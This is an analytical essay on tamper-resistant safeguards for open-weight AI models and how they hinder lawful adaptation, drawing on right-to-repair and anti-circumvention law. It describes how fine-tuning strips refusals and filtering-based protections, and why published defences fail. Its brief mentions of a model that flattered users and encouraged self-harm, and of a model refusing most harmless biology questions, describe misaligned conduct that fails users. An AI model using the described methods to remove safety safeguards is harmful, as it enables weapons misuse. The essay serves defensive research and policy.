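# Tamper-resistant AI models and legitimate adaptation: how to weigh them, what exemptions could look like, and who should decide

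## Background: model safeguards, fine-tuning and digital locks

A safeguard in an artificial intelligence (AI) model is anything that a developer puts into or around the model to prevent harmful use. Some developers want safeguards that last even when other people train the model further. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the model, up to a stated effort by the person changing it. It hinders people who want to do harm, but it can also hinder legitimate adaptation, which is a change to a model for a lawful purpose by someone with a good reason to make it.

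Suppose a hospital laboratory wants a language model that reads its culture results and clinical notes, names the likely organism and flags clusters of cases early. The laboratory downloads a model and starts training it on several years of its own infectious-disease records. But the model's developer, worried about biological weapons, had removed most writing about dangerous pathogens from the original training data and taken further steps to make the subject hard to teach the model later. The safeguard blocks the laboratory's project even though it is lawful and useful.

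The case is hypothetical, but both halves have real counterparts. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026) used a single graphics card to train Google's Gemma 2 27B on 500 notes from Japanese outpatient clinics to extract symptoms, onset dates and vaccination history. It scored 0.906 on a measure that penalises both missed items and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A commercial model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.875 without any extra training, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The appeal of the fine-tuned model was that the clinics' records could stay in a closed environment.

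Some developers restrict what a model can do by filtering its training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) describe two biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose developers left out large sets of viral genomes or proteins. When the researchers filtered the data for their own protein models, performance suffered mostly on proteins from viruses that infect humans, the ones that matter to a hospital. Those specialised models read protein sequences, not clinical notes, but developers also filter the training data of language models, and the filters are imprecise. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that one filter for hazardous biology also removed many harmless documents.

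### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Gemma 2 27B, for example, has about 27 billion. Training sets their values. To run a model, a computer turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and change it.

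An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes this from open source in the full sense, where the developer also publishes the training data and code. Alternatively, a company can keep the weights on its servers and let customers send text and receive text, usually through a programming interface (API). The company can then monitor how people use the model, close an account, or change the model at any time.

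The same company can offer both a hosted service and downloadable weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that requires separate approvals for each, so a model cleared for DeepSeek's own servers does not automatically qualify for download.

Hospitals rarely choose a model on quality alone. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), which studies radiology reports, lists three drawbacks of relying on a hosted model: patient data generally cannot leave the institution, per-query fees add up over a large archive, and the model may change while people are relying on it. Such changes also occur in biology. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows how models respond to a fixed set of biology prompts.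 In early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering the harmless prompts jumped from about 37% to 57%. Before the jump, it was refusing most of the legitimate questions. A laboratory procedure built around that model would have behaved differently from one week to the next.

Once a model's weights are openly released, nobody can take them back. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its hosted model GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, and the company reverted to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the developer Thinking Machines Lab says it wants people to own, run and customise its models, and accepts that release is irreversible.

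### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change what it knows or does. The laboratory would prepare clinical notes, each paired with the output it wants. A program runs the model on a note, measures how far the result is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

Changing every weight takes a lot of memory, so most people with modest equipment use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on beside them. The weights sit in large tables, or matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, for example, holds about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of a full table of corrections, LoRA trains two thin matrices: B, with 4,096 rows and (say) 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The adapted model uses W +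 BA where the original used W. B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. LoRA relies on the correction for a narrow task being simple enough to fit in B and A, and in practice it usually is.

The resulting add-on can be very small. In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026), an add-on trained on medical examination questions for a model with 596 million weights was 40 megabytes. A variant, QLoRA, also compresses the original weights during training, which let Yoshihara and colleagues fit a 27-billion-weight model onto one card. An add-on that removes a safeguard need not be bigger than one that reads clinical notes, and either is as easy to share as a few photographs.

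Users can also give a model specialist knowledge without fine-tuning, by putting reference text in the prompt. Perkins, Anderson and Spies (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented generation salvages poor performance from large language models*, found that this improved the performance of general models that did badly on microbiology questions, where a confident error may mean a wrongly identified organism. This will be enough for some laboratories. It helps less when the task requires a skill, such as reliably reading one hospital's abbreviations across a million notes, and it does not stop a model from refusing to discuss the subject.

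### Refusals, and why they come off

A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. The developer later trains it to refuse harmful requests, by showing it examples of refusals or rewarding it for refusing, until it also refuses similar requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. Companies that host their models usually also add filters, which are separate programs that scan the model's inputs and outputs.

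The filters are the easiest part to defeat, because a person who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. Trained refusals take slightly more work, but they are stored in the model's weights, so the procedure that added them can also remove them. A few examples of compliance with harmful requests can be enough. Researchers have tried to harden models against this, but the November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites work that reversed the hardening with fewer than 100 examples. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences. For every model, at least one attack removed the refusals and left most of the model's ability intact. Attackers work in private and can try as often as they like. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to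 switch safeguards off.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless and nobody intends it. Hossain and colleagues class this side effect as accidental tampering. For example, if a hospital trains a model only on clinical notes, the model may become less likely to refuse requests the hospital never considered.

Hosted models have a version of the same weakness wherever the company sells fine-tuning as a service. In one experiment, fine-tuning through OpenAI's own interface removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a company that runs the fine-tuning can screen the data, test the result and withdraw the model, which it cannot do once it has published the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which cites the experiment, therefore goes too far in concluding that limits on the release of weights miss the real vulnerability.

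Developers who publish weights can therefore take two approaches. They can assume that users will remove the safeguards and assess whether the model's risks are tolerable without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, and *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Or developers can try to build safeguards that fine-tuning does not easily undo, chiefly by filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some developers have cited this filtering to justify open release.

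This kind of safeguard hinders laboratories because a filtered model has to learn the subject from scratch, whereas a model that refuses still contains the knowledge a lawful user needs. So far, this is easy to overcome with the right data. Maiwald and colleagues restored the missing ability in their largest protein model for about $80 of computing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that sturdier methods have yet to work on the largest models. If they do, they will hinder laboratories as much as attackers.

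### The right to repair and the law on digital locks

Owners of tractors, phones and medical devices have been arguing with manufacturers about locks for much longer. The right-to-repair movement wants people to be able to mend the products they buy or take them to a shop of their choice. The Repair Association's *Our Vision* asks manufacturers for their own diagnostic tools, manuals and spare parts, permission to bypass software locks that prevent repair, and an end to licence agreements that take back part of what the buyer paid for. The movement has begun to win some of this. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission and five states settled their lawsuit against the tractor maker Deere, which had kept the full version of its repair software for authorised dealers. *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026) reported that the order, which went to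 a judge for approval, requires Deere to make diagnostic and repair tools available to owners and independent shops. Deere had called the lawsuit baseless. The European Commission's *Directive on repair of goods* explains that manufacturers of certain products sold in the European Union may no longer use contract terms, hardware or software to impede repair unless "legitimate and objective factors" justify it. The list of products is short, and Right to Repair Europe (2026), a campaign group, stresses that this is no universal right. It adds that only a handful of member states had reported their national rules complete the day before the deadline of 31 July 2026.

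Anti-circumvention law, by contrast, punishes people who break digital locks, the technological protection measures that copyright owners use to control access to works such as films and computer programs. The WIPO Copyright Treaty (1996) requires its members to provide legal remedies against breaking these locks. In the United States, those remedies are in section 1201 of title 17, which the U.S. Copyright Office reproduces in *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*. The section forbids decrypting a work without the copyright owner's authority, or acting in any other way to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" an access lock. It separately forbids making or supplying tools whose main purpose is to circumvent. A person can violate the ban on circumvention without copying anything. A tractor's software is a copyrighted work, so a farmer who breaks its lock merely to find out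 why the engine has stopped can violate the statute unless an exemption applies. An exemption permits what the general rule forbids for a stated class of people or uses. Some exemptions are permanent, and the Librarian of Congress grants others for three years at a time.

### Three barriers

The laboratory may face technical, contractual and legal barriers. With a technical barrier, the model resists the change, so the training fails, costs too much or damages the model's other abilities. A contractual barrier is the user's agreement to a downloaded model's licence or a hosted model's terms of service, which may rule out certain changes or uses. A user who breaks those terms risks a lawsuit or a closed account. A legal barrier is a statute such as section 1201, which applies even to people who haven't agreed to any terms.

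A user can face any one of these barriers without the others. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people modify and redistribute them with almost no conditions. Someone who fine-tunes such a model therefore faces almost no contractual barrier, even if its safeguards are hard to remove. A licence could also forbid a change that takes only an afternoon to make. The legal barrier is section 1201, which Congress wrote with locked films and programs in mind. It is far from obvious whether the section covers a tendency to refuse, or a gap in what a model has learned, since the person who fine-tunes an open-weight model already has the whole file.

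Contractual, legal and technical barriers also stop different people. A hospital has lawyers, insurers and a reputation to protect, so a line in a licence may be enough to make it give up on adapting a model. Someone who wants to make a weapon will ignore the licence and probably the law, so only the technical barrier is left to slow them down. Contract and law used alone therefore risk deterring mainly legitimate users, while a technical barrier, if it works at all, stops both groups.

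The developer can lift all three restrictions. It can supply a version of the model without the safeguard and waive the licence term. Section 1201 defines circumvention as something done without the copyright owner's authority, so the developer's consent would generally remove that barrier too, to the extent that it owns the rights. Deere was in much the same position with its repair software until regulators intervened, and farmers had good reason to think that its refusals served its dealers. A safeguard against biological weapons is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because it protects people who have no part in the negotiation between the developer and the laboratory. The question is who should be allowed to bypass a lock that exists for safety, by what means, and who should decide.

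## Tamper resistance: what it means and how far it works

Whether the hospital laboratory needs anyone's permission depends partly on how hard the safeguard is to remove. If an afternoon of fine-tuning removes it, the laboratory only has to worry about the licence and the law. If removing it costs nearly as much as training a new model, the laboratory needs the developer's help. Existing safeguards are much closer to the first case, but it is hard to say how close because researchers test them in different ways and their results often can't be compared.

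### A testable definition

A safeguard is tamper-resistant at budget B and threshold t if no change to the model, made with a stated set of methods and within budget B, raises the harmful capability above t. In symbols, write θ for the weights, M for the set of methods, c(a) for the cost of an attack a, and H for the score on a test of harmful capability. The safeguard is tamper-resistant if

H(a(θ)) ≤ t for every attack a in M with c(a) ≤ B.

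Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) use a looser definition in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, under which a safeguard is tamper-resistant if the model's safety score stays high after a broad range of strong attacks. They limit the attacker's compute, for example to 1,000 to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, where a step is one update of the weights. They exclude attackers who would spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since such attackers could train their own model without a safeguard.

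Many researchers measure harmful knowledge with the WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. They test expert knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous itself. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. A developer might claim that fine-tuning its model for up to 1,000 steps will never raise its score on the biology questions above 35%, and one such run that reached 40% would refute the claim.

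A claim that a model is tamper-resistant can't be refuted unless it states the attacker's budget. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so every model fails if the budget is unlimited. Almost every model passes if it is close to zero. The stated budget can differ even between versions of the same paper. In their 2024 preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers could not remove their safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". In the abstract of the conference version, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) changed "thousands" to "hundreds".

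Hossain and colleagues showed the same thing by experiment. They tuned a defence called Booster to resist a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful, and applied it to the model Qwen3-8B. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the undefended model scored 0.56 after the weak attack and the defended one scored 0.07. But a full-strength attack pushed every defended model in the experiment to at least 0.82, so a developer could honestly report strong or weak resistance depending on which attack it used.

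Even a budget in steps is ambiguous, because steps can cover different amounts of text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested with steps of about 33,000 tokens, the fragments into which a model divides text. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) used steps half that size.

The definition must also require that the model stay useful. Tamirisa and colleagues note that a developer could get excellent tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with random noise, but the model would be useless. Attacks need the same condition. Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped that condition, some attacks left Qwen3-8B willing to help with anything but much less capable, with its general score falling from 59% to 18%.

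Dahlgren and Muhamed build usefulness into the measure itself. Every 100 steps during an attack, they multiply the model's safety score by its general ability, and then they add up the products over the whole run:

resistance = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt, from the first step of the attack to the last.

Here t is the step number. A model whose safeguard lasts for 400 steps scores better than one whose safeguard fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. Oddly, the measure penalises a model that stops working when someone trains it for harm, although that is a good outcome for safety. If harmless training had the same effect, that would be bad for the laboratory.

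Finally, the definition covers every attack in the set, while testers can only try some of them. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their tests give a lower bound on how badly a model could behave. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, so any verdict that a safeguard is tamper-resistant is provisional.

### Prompts, unlearning and secret weights

Tamper resistance is different from resistance to prompts, though people often confuse the two. A cleverly worded request that gets around a refusal doesn't change the model's weights, and a model that withstands such requests can still be vulnerable to fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues tested representation rerouting, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful requests and works well against hostile prompts. After fine-tuning attacks, hostile prompts succeeded 84.8% of the time against the model with this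 protection, compared with 72.5% against the same model with only its ordinary refusal training.

Unlearning is a safeguard meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, and it may or may not be tamper-resistant. One leading method, RMU, trains the model so that dangerous text produces nearly random internal activity, while the model processes other text as before. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, RMU cut a model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 70.5% to 31.2%. After fine-tuning attacks, the average score rose back to 57.7%, so most of the knowledge had apparently remained in the model.

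Keeping the weights secret is also different from tamper resistance, because secrecy depends on who has the file. A company that hosts its model can rely on weak safeguards as long as outsiders cannot alter the weights. If someone steals or publishes the file, that protection ends, whereas tamper resistance stays with the file. O'Brien and colleagues therefore think their work is also relevant to hosted models, whose other protections sometimes fail.

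### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues' method is called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. The idea is to attack the model over and over during its training, and to adjust it each time so that the attack works less well. They start from a finished model, in their main experiments Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about 8 billion weights. They then proceed as follows:

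1. They give the model an ordinary safeguard, which does not have to be tamper-resistant.
2. They make a temporary copy and fine-tune it for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
3. They measure how far the attack has succeeded on the copy, and calculate which change to the weights would make it succeed less.
4. They apply that change to the original model, along with a correction that protects its general ability. This is one pass of the outer loop.
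5. They discard the copy and start again from step 2, for 750 passes in total.

Mathematically, the procedure looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

L_TR is low when the attacked copy still lacks the dangerous knowledge, and E is the average over different simulated attacks. L_retain is low when the model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity on that text changes little. The researchers set λ₁ to 4 and λ₂ to 1, which puts more emphasis on resistance. Calculating exactly how each change to the original weights carries through all 64 steps of the attack is impractical, so they approximate it by assuming that a small change to the original weights changes the attacked weights by the same amount.

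The choice of L_TR was crucial. The researchers got the best results by training the attacked copy to be maximally uncertain about the next token, which eventually held the attacker back for all 64 steps. When they tried the more obvious option of making the attacker's error as large as possible, the model learned to produce a huge error in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker could recover.

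They then attacked the finished models in 28 ways, mostly with 1,000 steps and sometimes with 5,000. The table gives the percentage of questions the models answered correctly. The last column covers general questions on other subjects.

| Subject removed | No safeguard | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | General questions, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
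| Biology | 70.5 | 57.7 | 24.0 | 31.3 | 67.3 → 54.9 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.6 | 29.2 | 27.6 | 68.2 → 57.9 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 39.9 | 26.3 | 29.5 | 68.2 → 55.8 |

These results were impressive for 2024. TAR kept the models close to guessing, and the protection extended well beyond the 64 steps it had trained against. In one test, the attacker made no progress after step 200 of 1,000, while a model with a standard unlearning safeguard failed in under 20 steps. But the figures after attacks are averages, and the definition above concerns the worst case, so one successful attack is enough to defeat the safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that two of the 28 attacks defeated TAR. TAR was also less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After fine-tuning, hostile prompts still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% without TAR, and the model's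 conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

The loss of general ability looks worse in later tests by other people. Hossain and colleagues used a harder test of general knowledge, on which a TAR model scored about 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the same model without TAR. Roughly 8 points of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked TAR last of 11 models, with a score of 0.145, compared with 0.316 for an ordinary Llama model of the same size. They asked only 100 questions per benchmark, so small differences in their ranking are unreliable, but this one is large. TAR did keep the dangerous knowledge down in their tests, but the model had lost most of its other abilities, so TAR is hard to recommend to developers and even harder to recommend to hospitals.

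### Deep Ignorance: leaving the knowledge out

Both TAR and unlearning start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data instead, so that an attacker would have to teach the model the subject from the beginning.

The relevant documents are hard to find among hundreds of millions. The researchers first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of them to be flagged and were kept without further checks. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, selected which of the rest to remove. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In a stricter version, the researchers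 skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models did much worse on the biology questions and about as well as the unfiltered model on everything else tested. The researchers then fine-tuned them on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the other safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. That matters for users like the laboratory, who might otherwise weaken a safeguard by accident.

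O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms. The whole attack took 17 hours on two high-end graphics cards and used 300 million tokens, about 0.06% as many as the model's original training. Anyone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. The researchers think good data may be the real obstacle. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for building the WMDP datasets and questions, and guess that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. This is plausible for knowledge that few people have written down. The obstacle disappears where the missing data is easy to get, as Maiwald and colleagues found when they restored a protein model's missing ability for $80.

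Filtering has another limit, unrelated to fine-tuning, which is that a filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. So a filtered model connected to a search engine could still work with dangerous information it finds. How much this helps an attacker is debatable, since someone who can search for the information could also read it without the model. (A hosted service could also benefit, by supplying the missing text only to users it trusts.) Adding a safeguard that disrupts the processing of harmful text reduced the problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood the researchers' attacks when they combined different kinds.

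Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents. It does much less against tendencies such as abusive language or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, which don't require specialist knowledge. In the studies that Casper and colleagues review, filtering out a whole scientific field gave lasting protection, but filtering out a narrow topic did not. They also mention an ineffective attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and add that developers usually publish too little about their filters for anyone to work out why they fail. Computer security may be the hardest case, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

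### TamperBench: a common test for refusals

By 2025 researchers had proposed dozens of defences, nearly all tested by the people who invented them. Outside researchers have broken many of them, usually with far less effort than the original papers suggested. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best result to survive testing by others was several hundred.

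In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues ran the same nine attacks on each of 21 models, trying 40 different settings for each combination of attack and model, as a patient attacker might. They asked the altered models to help with harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. For each combination, they kept the most harmful result among the altered versions that had lost no more than 10% of the model's general ability. This measure comes close to the definition at the start of this section, because it is based on the worst case the researchers could find and leaves out attacks that wreck the model.

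All 21 models reached at least 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR did best among the five models with added defences, lowering the worst case by 0.12, but it had the serious drawback described above. The researchers also applied seven published defences themselves to three different models. None of the seven withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some drastically reduced the model's general ability and still left it easy to misuse.

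Greater size did not make the model more resistant either. In a smaller set of tests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under an attack that took the 8-billion-weight version to 0.83. The larger model probably also gives better answers once it stops refusing, which would make a successful attack more harmful.

TamperBench measures whether refusals survive tampering, mostly in models with 8 billion weights or fewer. It is strong evidence that developers cannot yet make refusals last in an open-weight model. Hossain and colleagues did not test models with filtered training data, so TamperBench is little evidence for or against the filtering in Deep Ignorance.

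### The defences of 2026

Researchers proposed more defences in 2026, which fall roughly into three groups: versions of TAR that need less compute, stronger versions of filtering, and methods that make a model hard to fine-tune for any purpose.

TAR takes a lot of compute because it simulates a fresh attack for every adjustment to the model, which is why its simulated attacks are short. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a method that makes longer attacks practical by reusing them. It runs one long attack on a copy of the model and records how much the attack changed each weight. For each of many adjustments, it then adds the recorded changes to the current weights and trains the model to respond safely with those changes in place. The researchers prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that longer simulated attacks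 make the training more accurate and that reusing the same attack repeatedly adds only a small error.

PATCHER cut the success rate of attacks by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on three benchmarks, compared with the next-best method. All three figures come from attacks that used the same training dataset. On the first benchmark, those attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time against PATCHER and 56.0% of the time against ordinary safety training. When the researchers attacked with a different dataset, the success rates were almost the same, at 71.4% and 76.1%. The main experiments used a small model of 1.5 billion weights. PATCHER looks like an improvement on TAR, but its success depends heavily on which data the attacker chooses, which a developer can't control.

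Filtering has made more progress. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases and kept the rest of each document. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one thirtieth. These figures describe how little the models had learned, and don't directly measure how much training it would take to teach them afterwards. To test that, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical articles until they matched the unfiltered one. This took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, which is a much smaller advantage.

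In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further in *DETER*. They also used medicine, and removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed text to take one step in the opposite direction, which made the model slightly worse at predicting medical text. The added protection was much greater in the larger model. At 113 million weights, an attacker needed about 3 times as much medical text to undo the safeguard as to undo filtering alone. At roughly 1 billion weights, the attacker needed 20 times as much. General ability hardly declined, but ability in biology, the field closest to medicine, fell noticeably.

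The twentyfold increase brought resistance to only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010% of the model's training data. Filtering alone lasted for 0.10 million tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had reported resistance to about 300 million with the same general technique, 3,000 times as many. Much of the difference probably comes from the thresholds. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the filtered model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, which is a low bar for a small model that has never specialised in medicine. O'Brien and colleagues tested larger models on specialised exam questions. Neither approach is wrong, but comparing the two token budgets without considering the thresholds would make filtering appear to have become thousands of times weaker within a year or so.

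The remaining group of methods makes a model hard to train on anything. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes a method that inserts extra layers into the model and rescales its weights so that the changes cancel out and the outputs stay exactly the same. But small changes to some of the weights now have a large effect on the error, so fine-tuning has to take tiny steps to avoid overshooting and can become arbitrarily slow. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) tests another such lock over 5,000 training steps. At one setting, the locked model improved until about step 4,100 and then got rapidly worse, while an unlocked copy kept improving.

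These locks work regardless of what the training data contains, so they would block training on the laboratory's clinical notes as well as on a weapons manual. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims only to stop a released model from acquiring one designated capability, while keeping it useful for everything else. That would suit both the developer and most lawful users if it worked on large models against determined attackers. It could still hinder the laboratory if the designated capability were close to the one the laboratory needs.

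### What policymakers can rely on

For now, tamper resistance makes removing a safeguard harder but does not prevent it. Casper and colleagues say that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous", and Glarou and Jaggi also describe their goal as making removal more demanding. Even the strongest results above come from tests with tampering budgets well under 0.1% of the original training budget.

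Tamper resistance can still be useful if it only makes safeguards harder to remove. It deters people with little skill or patience, and it protects users who would otherwise weaken a safeguard by accident. But only one person has to defeat it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that once someone has made a harmful version of an open-weight model, others can copy and share it. A regulator should therefore compare the resources needed to remove the safeguards with those of the most capable person who might publish an unlocked model. A typical user's resources matter much less. The framework also notes that the largest open-weight models need so much computing that, for now, mainly well-resourced groups can fine-tune them. The price of hardware therefore provides some protection, which will shrink as hardware gets cheaper.

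So a developer should not rely on tamper resistance alone to justify releasing a model that would be intolerably dangerous without its safeguards. The framework recommends a larger margin of safety for open-weight models than for hosted ones, so that developers act sooner on warning signs in pre-release tests. The term "tamper-resistant" should carry no weight in a licence, law or safety report unless the developer says which attacks it tried, with what budget and up to what threshold, and how much the safeguard reduced the model's general ability. Ideally, someone other than the developer would run the tests, because outsiders have often got very different results.

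Safeguards also differ in whom they burden. A lock on all training hinders a laboratory about as much as it hinders an attacker. With filtering, the main difficulty may be finding good data, and a hospital with years of clinical records and access to medical literature could do that more easily than someone trying to assemble a dataset on weapons. If so, filtering burdens lawful users less than a lock does, even though it leaves them with a model that knows less about their subject.

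## Legitimate adaptation: who needs it and what a lock costs them

Tests of tamper resistance measure what a safeguard costs an attacker. Finding out what it costs a hospital takes a different experiment. Take two copies of a model that differ only in that one has the safeguard, fine-tune both on the same lawful task with the same data and budget, and score them. The adaptation cost is the gap:

C(T, b) = S_T(unlocked model after fine-tuning) − S_T(locked model after fine-tuning)

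Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a locked and an unlocked copy of a model for the same task, with the same budget. If the unlocked copy named the right organism in 90% of cases and the locked copy in 84%, the lock would have lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points. The laboratory might close the gap with more data or computing, which would take more money and time. If the gap never closes, the laboratory gives up the project or starts again with another model.

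Researchers rarely fine-tune both the locked and unlocked copies of a model and compare the results. Some compare the copies only before fine-tuning, which shows the damage the safeguard did but not how well the model still learns. Others fine-tune only the locked copy. This shows that it can learn something, but without an unlocked copy for comparison, they can't tell how much more the model would learn without the safeguard.

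### How close the task is to the lock

A well-aimed biosecurity safeguard should barely affect some adaptations. For example, a hospital that trains a model to write discharge letters in its house style doesn't need anything the safeguard withholds.

A lock can also hinder an adaptation by accident. Locks that make all training slow or unstable hinder everyone, including the hospital with its letters. Data filters can do so by mistakenly removing harmless documents. The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used for *Deep Ignorance* included "pathogen". In the final stage of training, their stricter filter removed 9.4% of the documents, while the version with a classifier removed 5.0%. The classifier therefore labeled nearly half of the stricter filter's removals harmless. Losing those documents would probably affect clinical laboratories most.

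Finally, a lock may block an adaptation by design, because the lawful user wants the ability that the safeguard withholds. Toxicologists need to know how poisons work, virologists study dangerous viruses, and malware analysts take apart attackers' programs. Safety researchers often need models that don't refuse. To produce TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues altered models thousands of times, mostly to remove refusals. Casper and colleagues cite the release of DeepSeek R1 as an example of open weights enabling independent safety research on a nearly state-of-the-art model.

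The infectious-disease laboratory falls between the last two groups. It wants to adapt a model for ordinary clinical microbiology, which no developer means to prevent. But if the developer restricted pathogens as a whole subject, the restriction covers the laboratory's project too.

### Why training cannot tell a virologist from an attacker

Fine-tuning takes existing weights, data and settings, and produces new weights. The user's identity and purpose are not inputs, so a virologist and an attacker who train the same model on the same papers with the same settings get the same result, apart from random variation.

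The mathematics behind one recent lock makes this concrete. In a single training step, the weights move by −ηg, where η is the step size and g is the gradient, the direction in which the error on the training data increases fastest. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* separates out the part of g that affects the forbidden ability, here written g_F, and derives a limit on how much one small step can raise that ability:

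gain ≤ η · L · ‖g_F‖, plus terms that become negligible for small steps

The constant L measures how sharply the ability responds to changes in the weights. The lock is meant to make g_F small. But g_F depends only on the model and the data, so a virology paper produces the same gradient whoever downloaded it.

When a lock blocks an adaptation on purpose, how well it resists misuse and how much it holds back lawful users can be the same quantity. If an attacker and a virologist train the locked model on the same data, and the same test measures what both want, the model's shortfall on that test is both the public's protection from the attacker and the virologist's loss. O'Brien and colleagues describe fine-tuning a filtered model on papers related to biological threats as an attack. A research group that wanted an assistant for the same literature might do much the same thing and call it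 adaptation, and its model would still lag behind an unfiltered one.

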